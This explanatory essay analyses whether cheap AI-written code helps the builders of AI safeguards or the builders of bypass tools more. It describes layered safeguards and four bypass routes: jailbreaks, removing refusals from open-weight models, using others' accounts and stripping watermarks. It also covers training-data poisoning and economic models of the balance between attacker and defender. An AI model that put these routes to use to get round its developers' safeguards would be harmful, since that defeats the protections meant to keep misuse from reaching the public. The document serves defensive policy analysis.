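# Cheaper software and the cost of bypassing AI safeguards

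## What AI safeguards are and what it costs to get past them

An AI safeguard is a technical or access measure meant to prevent misuse of an AI system. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, and check who holds them. A bypass tool is software or a service that gives users a ready-made way past a safeguard. Safeguards and bypass tools both consist largely of software, which AI has made much cheaper to write. If a program costs a tenth of what it did, who benefits more, the builders of safeguards or the builders of bypass tools?

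It is not obvious whether cheaper software helps developers or attackers more. One safeguard covers every user of a model, so a developer who can build it cheaply gets a lot for the money. But an attacker needs to find only one opening that the developer has missed. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of research with advisers from 30 countries, cites some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Its first example is that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make the model misbehave in response to particular prompts. This shows how small an attack can be, but not what the attack or the defence costs. Slipping documents into training data is also different from getting a finished model to help with a request it should refuse. The report's claim does not supply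 cost figures, but it is a good reason to look for them.

### The layers around a hosted model

People can reach a hosted model only through the servers of its developer or another provider. The strongest models are hosted. Every request passes through machines that the provider controls, so the provider can add protections, change them at short notice and block users. The protections can be separated from the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

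The innermost layer is refusal training. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, or rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Nearly all developers of leading models also attack their own models and train on the attacks that worked, which is called adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, so they can only respond to attacks that somebody has already invented. They also can't simply increase the training, because it makes models refuse harmless requests too, as Clifford pointed out in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 era.

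Filters run outside the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) outlines a typical arrangement for a hypothetical developer. One classifier, a program trained to sort harmful text from harmless, rejects bad requests before they reach the model. Another reads the request and the answer together and blocks the answer if it is harmful. Both log the incident. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each for its own type of violation, across trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The company pays for that computing with every conversation, no matter how cheaply it wrote the classifiers.

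Some misuse looks innocent when each message is viewed alone, so developers monitor accounts as well as messages. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence campaign that no single request would reveal. The company can then warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a human reviewer also reports the worst cases to the authorities.

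The main reason for identity checks is that a banned user could otherwise open a new account in a minute. Anthropic asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and the process usually takes under five minutes, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The company has introduced the check for only a few uses, and its revised policy does not cover business customers or those who connect their own software to the model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. OpenAI also uses identity checks to give some people wider access. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for vetted security workers, while ordinary users stay behind the baseline safeguards. Applicants go through a government ID check, and members who don't log in with a hardware-backed key get only standard access, according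 to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Developers stack these layers because each one misses some requests, which the next may catch. Engineers call this defence in depth. It helps less against someone who sets out to defeat each layer in turn, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such attacks succeeded.

### Open-weight models and marked outputs

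An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers and smaller companies benefit greatly from such models because they can study and adapt them without paying to train their own. But most of the layers just described depend on the model running on the developer's servers. When other people run the model themselves, they can switch off the filters, and the developer has no account to monitor. The trained-in refusals remain, but basic techniques remove them cheaply, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing. The developer also can't undo a release, because even if hosting sites delete their copies, other people will have kept theirs.

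Removing hazardous material from the data before training is one protection that stays with the weights. The model never learns the material, so a quick edit cannot restore it. Developers have been slow to report work of this sort. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review of model documentation, found few safeguards of any kind and no mention of training meant to make a model resist tampering.

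Another group of safeguards applies to a model's output. A watermark is a faint pattern that software can detect, such as a slight bias in word choice or a texture across the pixels of an image. Metadata stored in the file can record the same information openly. When an output has neither, detectors look for statistical signs of machine authorship, with limited success. None of these measures prevents anyone from generating content, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that watermarks and tracking make outputs less anonymous by tying them to their source. This helps against faked videos and fraudulent letters, which do harm only if their audience believes they are genuine, but it hardly affects someone who wants information for private use.

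### Four ways round

People get past these protections by four routes, and cheap software helps with some of them more than others.

The first way is to use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to help with a request its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key.

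Users can alter a downloaded copy of an open-weight model until it no longer refuses, so they don't need to persuade it. They can then share the altered copy. Anyone who stole a hosted model's weights could do the same, though there was no confirmed public case of such a theft by December 2025.

Another way to get past safeguards is to use somebody else's account, whether shared, bought or stolen. The filters still run, but someone else passed the identity check, and any ban applies to an identity the user can abandon. Accounts with more access are more attractive to thieves, so OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* requires stronger login protection for individuals who use its most permissive cybersecurity models.

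Finally, people can disguise the output by removing or blurring the marks that show where it came from. Bengio and colleagues report that fairly simple processing can strip, forge or degrade current watermarks.

Searching for jailbreaks and processing outputs are both easy to automate, so cheaper code should directly lower the cost of each. But an account in another person's name requires a document, a means of payment, and a person who has agreed to it or had their details stolen. Code does not produce these, although it may make them easier to fake.

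### The lock and the copied key

The first two of four cost terms are development cost and running cost. A development cost is incurred once and doesn't rise with use, like the cost of designing the lock on the front door of a block of flats. A running cost continues over time, like the monthly wages of the caretaker who watches the entrance. For a safeguard, running costs include computing and the staff who review flagged accounts. For a seller of bypass tools, they include computing, accounts, customer support, payment handling and the risk of arrest.

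An attacker trying to bypass a model's safeguards will fail some number of times before succeeding. The cost to break is the expected spending up to the first success, including the failed attempts. Once a bypass works, copying it costs almost nothing, and every copy works until the developer fixes the safeguard. The time that takes is the patch time. It may be short for a hosted model, since one fix blocks the bypass for everyone. For an open-weight model it never ends, because the developer cannot patch copies already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found that an older, publicly known bypass worked on it without modification.

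Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $1,000 to find a way past a safeguard and package it as a tool, and that the tool works for 100 uses before the developer closes the gap. Development then costs $10 a use, and accounts, computing and other expenses add $20, for a total of $30. If development becomes ten times cheaper, its share falls to $1 a use and the total to $21, so a 90% cut in development costs saves the attacker only 30%. If the developer also uses cheaper software to close the gap after 10 uses instead of 100, the total returns to $30. The attacker's saving therefore depends on how much of the original cost was development and on how the defender uses the cheaper software.

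Cost to break is also the hardest of the four to observe. FAR.AI's estimates run from $58 for one leading model to more than $14,000 for the best defended, but FAR.AI assumes an attacker who uses its own toolkit. The estimates also measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, which may differ from the price of buying one. The upper figure means only that the testers had found no jailbreak by then. One of the two models they failed to jailbreak was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

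### Why a breakable safeguard can be worth having

A safeguard can either prevent misuse entirely or make it take more money or time than most people will spend. Nearly all existing safeguards are of the second kind. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but it makes little sense to judge these safeguards by whether anyone at all can get through.

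Clymer and colleagues turn this into a small model, with time as the currency. Let B(t) be the chance that a novice causes serious harm after t days of effort with an unprotected model, and A(t) the same chance once safeguards are in place. The novice makes Q useful requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days in total. Then

A(r/Q + E(r)) = B(r/Q).

The novice gets just as far as before, but later. Suppose 200 requests, at ten a day, would have given an even chance of success by day 20. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the even chance comes on day 60, and everyone who would have given up between day 20 and day 60 now stops before reaching it. To estimate the risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long different people would persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts a year and the damage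 each success would do. One safeguard in the scheme directly targets the price of jailbreaks. The developer buys them on the black market whenever they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.

A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy brings E(r) down almost to zero, and the outcome then depends on how quickly the developer patches it. The same researchers simulated a sudden collapse of this kind. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to cross the danger line because serious attempts take a long time, so a developer who responded within one month would have been quick enough. They call their simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it does not cover harms that take only a few requests or a few days, for which a month's delay is far too long.

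Delay also benefits society at large. The cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so cheaper and less guarded models will later be able to do whatever the leading models can do today. Strong safeguards on the leading models postpone the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can prepare. Its length depends on how soon an unguarded model catches up, which the builder of the safeguard does not control.

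Several kinds of evidence bear on who gains from cheaper software. Economic models can show which side benefits under stated assumptions, but they cannot supply the numbers. The history of criminal software markets shows what people did when attack tools became cheap, though with older technology. Safeguard tests estimate the cost of getting past safeguards under the testers' own rules, and developers' accounts give some idea of what protection costs to run at the few companies that publish figures. Observing the tools on sale and the people who use them comes closest to measuring real misuse, but it misses whatever buyers and sellers manage to hide.

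## How far the cost of producing software has fallen

Estimates of how AI has changed the cost of writing software range from a small increase to a fall of more than 99%. Much of this variation comes from measuring different things. Trials that time experienced programmers on their own projects give low estimates of the savings. The highest estimates come from the cost of running an AI agent, a model that works through a task by running commands and checking the results, while it rebuilds a whole program by itself. Both kinds of estimate can be correct, but neither includes everything needed to provide someone with a working tool.

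### Trials with working programmers

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reported two trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, in early 2025, sixteen developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own mature projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). Surveys of how productive programmers feel are therefore weak evidence of their actual productivity.

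The first trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR began a second that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and 4% for the new ones (15% faster to 9% slower), so neither result rules out zero effect. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

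METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other people declined to take part. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Some who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. Random assignment is still the best way to separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who choose to use it, but it only works on tasks that developers are willing to do with or without AI, and by late 2025 those were probably the tasks where AI helped least.

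Company records include people and tasks that are missing from such trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The researchers measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in the shared code. They compared each developer's output before and after the first use of AI, and subtracted the general trend, which they estimated from colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. It reached 1.5 times the old level under the strictest controls and came close to double in April 2026. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

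*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found a smaller gain at Microsoft, where engineers who took up coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers already had AI assistants in their editors, so the 24% is only what the agents added.

If pay stays the same, 24% more output lowers the labour cost of each change by about 19%, and a doubling halves it. However, neither company assigned the tools at random, and a pull request is a rough measure of value. He and colleagues also consider their company an unusually favourable case, because it put no limit on spending for AI tools. A fall of between a fifth and a half is a fair estimate for professional teams in early 2026, before counting the cost of the AI tools. The share of code that AI writes is a much weaker guide to cost.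 Google's chief executive put it at 75% of the company's new code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, but Google's engineers still have to approve that code.

### The length of tasks that models can finish

Other evidence measures what a model can do without a programmer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates software tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The human time measures how hard a task is, and the model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

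At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the forecast much too conservative. In November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

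The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. The 12-hour estimate had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and most of the human times in the November tasks are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow.

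Some doublings of the AI time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The larger problem is that METR's main series uses tidy tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared it with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizon was about 16 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes in Google's. The horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of model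 ability, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

How far the cost has fallen depends a lot on how often the work has to succeed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. That is very useful to someone who can spot and discard the failures, but much less useful to someone who can't. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

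The length of the tasks a model can complete also doesn't measure what the work costs. Having a model do a week's work might cost $5 or $50,000, and only actual bills would show which.

### Programs rebuilt for a known price

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether an agent can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. One target was gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on one rarely used command. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. At the $50 an hour that METR paid in its second trial, this would cost $4,000 to $34,000, or 16 to 135 times what the agent cost. Professional programmers often charge more, which would widen the gap.

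The $251 paid for one successful run. The best model in June 2026 solved 56% of the test, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and a customer would have to pay for the failures too. That might double the price, but it would still be far below an engineer's wages. A single run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. Most coding tests stop an agent after $1 to $10, so they may miss much of what it could do with a realistic budget.

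The models may have seen these programs before, since the originals are open source and their code was probably in the training data. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models had rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorization, and had failed on some that did. Memorization may have helped, but it doesn't seem to account for most of the success. The ability is also recent. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

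The test's design also makes the work unusually suitable for an agent. As Epoch AI explains, the agent can run the original program with any input and see what comes out. It also gets the documentation and a set of example tests. Nobody has to write down what the program should do, because the agent can find out by running the original. The agent can run its own version against the tests, find a mismatch, change the code and try again for days without a person reading anything. A separate set of hidden tests, about a third of the total on average, stops it from passing by storing the expected answers.

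Anyone copying a commercial game or an office program has much the same advantage, because they can run the original and compare their copy with it. But moving images and menus are harder to compare than text, and MirrorCode covers only command-line programs.

Automatic checks also help in training. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, and this works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. METR also asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, a task with no automatic score, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

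Builders of safeguards and builders of bypass tools both do some work that a computer can easily check, such as whether a filter catches a known attack or whether a model refused a request. It is harder to check whether a filter will stop attacks nobody has tried yet, or whether a model's answer is correct and useful. Cheap agents should therefore help each side most with variations on what it already knows.

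### Breaking a signature scheme for $100,000

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures designed to remain secure against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. An Anthropic researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. Model use cost roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave the model advice on managing the project.

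The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key falls from 2^64 units to 2^38, about 67 million times less. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, notes that the demonstration targeted a deliberately weakened version and that the attack extends well-known tools without inventing new mathematics. The cryptographer finds the second point especially worrying, because a great many other systems could be vulnerable to someone patiently recombining known methods.

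A hundred thousand dollars is far more than the $251 for gotree, but no human team had found this attack, so there is no wage bill to compare it with. The figure is also the cost of a successful search, so an attacker can't use it to predict the cost of searching a system that may have no such flaw.

Anthropic's second result shows that the remaining expense is researchers' time. In about a week, and for a similar sum, the same model found a faster attack on a version of AES shortened from 10 rounds to 7. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and the attack is far too slow to use in practice. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, and Anthropic counts several hundred hours for learning the necessary cryptography, checking the claim and writing the paper. The attack on HAWK was much easier to verify because it runs from start to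 finish, so anyone can watch it recover a key.

### What has not become as cheap

Checking is a large expense in ordinary software too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that the company had to undo stayed flat, so the lighter review did not obviously make the average change worse, but with more output there were more changes to undo. *Vibe Coding* summarizes a larger set of records, covering 22,000 developers at some 4,000 teams. In those records, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output by May 2026. This comparison can't prove that AI caused the bugs, but it suggests that some of the money saved on writing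 code is spent on reviewing and fixing it.

Repairing software takes more care than writing new code. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that AI will fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because a fix often requires broader testing and a better understanding of the whole system. Customers also put off installing updates that might break something. The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to wait for customers to update, but it still has to make sure that a new filter doesn't block ordinary users.

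Maintenance has probably become cheaper, though less so than new work. He and colleagues found large gains in newer codebases and hardly any in old ones. A rebuilt program is finished once it passes its tests, whereas a bypass tool for a hosted model may stop working whenever the developer changes a safeguard. Someone must then notice the failure, find another bypass and send it to users. The developer must likewise notice each new attack, find a way to block it and update the safeguards.

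Other expenses have little to do with code. A seller has to find customers, take their money and answer their complaints. AI can handle some of the complaints, but it can't give an unknown seller a reputation, and buyers of illegal tools have good reason to worry about being cheated. Accounts on a hosted model still require money or someone's identity. A company that sells safeguards also has to earn trust, because customers want evidence that a filter works before they deploy it.

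Agents also bring a running cost that programmers didn't have before. According to Udinmwen, some of OpenAI's researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that one Meta employee used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at the list price of a leading model. These are extreme users at companies with enormous budgets, but anyone who has an agent watch for changes and rewrite a tool every week still has to pay for it every week.

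OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but says that other bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from rising as quickly.

### Coding's share of the bill

Suppose coding is 30% of the cost of a product and becomes ten times cheaper. A product that used to cost $100 had $30 of coding in it, which now costs $3. The other $70 stays the same, so the total is $73 and the saving is 27%. In general, if coding makes up a share s of the total and becomes k times cheaper, the total falls by

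s × (1 − 1/k).

Engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law, which originally described how much faster a computer gets when one part of its work speeds up. The 30% share is realistic for commercial software. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work over a program's life, though the figure will vary widely between a bank's payment system and a weekend project.

| Coding's share of total cost | Coding 2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper |
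|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 15% | 27% | 29.7% |
| 80% | 40% | 72% | 79.2% |

The table gives the fall in total cost. After the first tenfold drop in the cost of coding, further drops save little unless coding was a very large share of the total to begin with. In the 30% case, coding is $3 of the remaining $73, so free code would save only another 4%. The disagreement between the trials and the benchmarks therefore matters somewhat less, because a business that spends most of its money on other things saves little more if agents make code 100 times cheaper instead of 10.

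The formula assumes that other costs stay the same, but they may change. If review was $20 of the original $100 and rises by half, to $30, because there is more doubtful code to read, the saving shrinks from 27% to 17%. If agents also take over testing and customer support, the saving grows. The evidence on review suggests that review costs have already risen in some companies, but automated review is spreading quickly and could reverse the increase.

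It also assumes that somebody would have made the product anyway. Schneier describes "instant software", programs that an AI writes for one person, who may delete them after use. Such a program needs no advertising, payment system or customer support, and its only user can judge whether it works. Coding may be nearly all of its cost, so the total can fall almost as far as the price of code. People who could not program at all used to have to hire someone who could, and many went without instead. On this reasoning, cheap code should help an established seller of bypass tools much less than it helps someone who wants such a tool for private use and already has access to the model.

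## What economic models predict when both sides' costs fall

Someone who sells a bypass tool has to earn back the cost of making it before the developer closes the gap it relies on. Let F be the development cost, L the number of weeks the tool works, k the number of customers, g the weekly margin on each customer, and r the weekly running cost, including an allowance for the risk of arrest. The tool pays if

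L(kg − r) > F.

Suppose a seller has 50 customers who each pay $10 a week, and running costs are $100 a week. The seller clears $400 a week, so a tool that cost $20,000 to develop must last 50 weeks to break even. If AI cuts the development cost to $2,000, the tool needs to last only five weeks. A gap that the AI developer closes after three months would have lost this seller money before, but is now profitable.

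Faster patching can cancel the seller's gain from cheaper development. Suppose the developer used to take 60 weeks to close a gap, which left the seller a profit of $4,000 on each tool. Building a tool then becomes ten times cheaper, but the developer also uses cheap software to patch in six weeks. The seller now makes $400 on each tool, so ten tools in a row would earn the same $4,000 over 60 weeks. In practice the seller would probably do somewhat worse than before, because they would have to find ten gaps instead of one and keep their customers through nine interruptions.

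If r exceeds kg, the seller loses money every week, and no fall in F can make the tool profitable. Higher running costs reduce the seller's profit long before that point. If they reach $450 a week, the seller clears only $50, and the $2,000 tool has to last 40 weeks to recover its cost instead of five. Anything that reliably raises r, such as cutting sellers off from payment services, would therefore still work when code is nearly free.

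Cheap development also brings in competitors. Suppose the whole market is 50 customers and each tool lasts 50 weeks. If a tool costs $20,000 to develop, there is room for one seller. At $2,000, a seller needs only 14 customers to break even, so there is room for three. The tenfold drop in development cost doesn't make room for ten sellers, because each still pays $100 a week to operate its tool. If the three undercut each other, most of the benefit goes to their customers, so bypass tools could become cheaper and more common while sellers earn no more than before.

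The break-even condition applies only to people who sell tools for profit. Hobbyists may publish a bypass for fun or credit, and a state can fund one from its intelligence budget without selling it. Some people need a bypass to work only once. Someone who expects to make $5,000 from an afternoon's access would not spend $20,000 on a tool but might well spend $2,000, even if the developer patched the flaw the next morning. Faster patching does little to stop such people, so they keep nearly all the benefit of lower development costs.

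### One flaw against all of them

The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates this with a program that has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. Anderson calculates that a defender with 10 million hours a year will find 100,000 bugs, and so has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. The stated figures actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes the defender's disadvantage larger than Anderson calculated.

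Anderson considers three possibilities that might help Brian. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers or a grey market for swapping discoveries, but that is still far less effort than Brian's. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs. For example, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might remove every bug of one common type. Third, the part of the system that has to be secure could be small enough to check completely. Anderson did not expect software companies to build systems that way, because it would make work harder for application developers.

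Some security specialists dispute the idea that attackers need only one flaw. *The worst truism in information security* points out that much useful defensive work doesn't remove any flaws. Isolating parts of a system from each other forces an attacker to chain several flaws together, and detection shortens the time an intruder has. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The arguments for attackers include the claim that they need only one success, and those for defenders include the claim that attackers must get through every defence. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help.

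Adding layers to an AI safeguard can raise the cost of bypassing it even as automation makes each attempt cheaper. Suppose one prompt in 100 gets past a model's refusal training, one in 100 gets past its output filter, and the two are independent. Then one prompt in 10,000 gets past both. At a dollar an attempt, the filter raises the expected cost of a bypass from $100 to $10,000. If automation cuts the price of an attempt to ten cents, the expected cost falls to $1,000, but a third independent layer of the same quality would raise it to $100,000. However, an attacker who can tell which layer blocked a prompt may be able to get past them one at a time, which could take about 200 attempts for the first two layers instead of 10,000. Whether layers multiply the cost or only add to it depends a lot on how much an attacker can learn from each failure.

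### How much protection is worth buying

Developers have limited money for safeguards. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect information. In their model, each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, so the firm should stop when the next dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

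To get numbers, Gordon and Loeb used two families of formulas for the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z dollars:

v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1).

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra spending, and α and β measure how much protection the money buys. They proved that in both families the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it did nothing, and is often much less. In one of their cases, the expected loss is $400,000, any attack would succeed without extra protection, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. The firm should spend $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach and reduces the expected loss to $200,000.

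Under the same formula, if each dollar buys ten times as much protection, the firm should spend only about $53,000, and its expected loss falls to about $63,000. If cheaper attack tools also make attacks ten times as likely, the expected loss returns to $200,000, and the firm should spend $190,000 on security, nearly twice as much as before either change.

This calculation takes the increase in attacks as given. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed, so their model can't predict how attackers would respond to better protection. They also assume a single period, no fixed costs and a firm that considers only average losses. Fixed costs would raise the spending share. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for other formulas, and Jan Willemson challenged it in a paper that Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) discusses.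 More importantly for AI, Gordon and Loeb's model excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so the 37% limit can't guide how much a developer should spend to keep a model from helping with a biological weapon.

A firm normally counts only its own losses, but AI misuse mostly harms other people. Anderson gives the example of disputed cash machine withdrawals, where American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks suffered much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. If the firm in Gordon and Loeb's example bore only a tenth of the $400,000 loss, it would do best to buy no extra protection. If security were also ten times cheaper, the firm would spend $10,000 and halve the risk. Cheaper safeguards may therefore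 matter most where developers have little reason to buy them.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the weakest point isn't always the best place to spend. Under their second formula, with the same $400,000 loss, extra protection is worth buying only when an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little risk left to remove, and above it a modest sum reduces the risk too little. If almost everyone can already bypass a safeguard, spending on it might not do much good unless it is completely replaced.

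### How the balance changes as both sides do more

Gordon and Loeb look at one side's budget. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, looked at what happens when both sides increase their effort together. Their main example is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, then the expected number of zero days is

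A × (N − D)/N,

where neither A nor D can exceed N. Take a system with ten flaws and two equally matched sides. If each finds one flaw, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5. If each finds nine, the number is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate forces at a gap in a thinly held border, but not once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line. They suggest treating better tools for finding flaws as an increase in effort by both sides. Cheaper software would then favour attackers until it became cheap enough for defenders to find most of the flaws.

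Applying this to Paddy and Brian shows how far costs might have to fall. The table uses Anderson's assumptions, with the arithmetic corrected, and multiplies both sides' testing hours by the same factor.

| Testing hours, both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Bugs only Paddy knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 10 | 10% | 9 |
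| 100 times as many | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times as many | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

A tenfold or hundredfold fall in the cost of testing is very bad for Brian, but a thousandfold fall almost ends the problem. So two people who accept this model could still disagree about whether cheaper software helps attackers, because they disagree about how thoroughly defenders search today or how much further costs will fall.

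Garfinkel and Dafoe simplify by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, and that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort until none are left. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they'll probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. New flaws favour the attacker, and developers who release a new model every few months presumably introduce many.

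The pattern also requires that the defender can eventually cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible in missile defence, where each interceptor has some chance of missing. If both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through, and the defender never reaches the point where more effort starts to help. An AI filter that misses one harmful request in 1,000 at random has the same problem. A user who sends ten times as many harmful requests gets ten times as many past it, even if the developer buys ten times as much computing to screen them. But if the filter's misses have a common cause that the developer can find and fix, the safeguard is more like the software in Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example. Cheap testing should then eventually favour the developer.

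### Repairing a safeguard round by round

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated testing and repair will close every gap in an AI system's defences. They begin with a fixed, finite list of N possible attacks and set three conditions:

- every attack that still works has at least some minimum chance, ε, of turning up in each round of testing;
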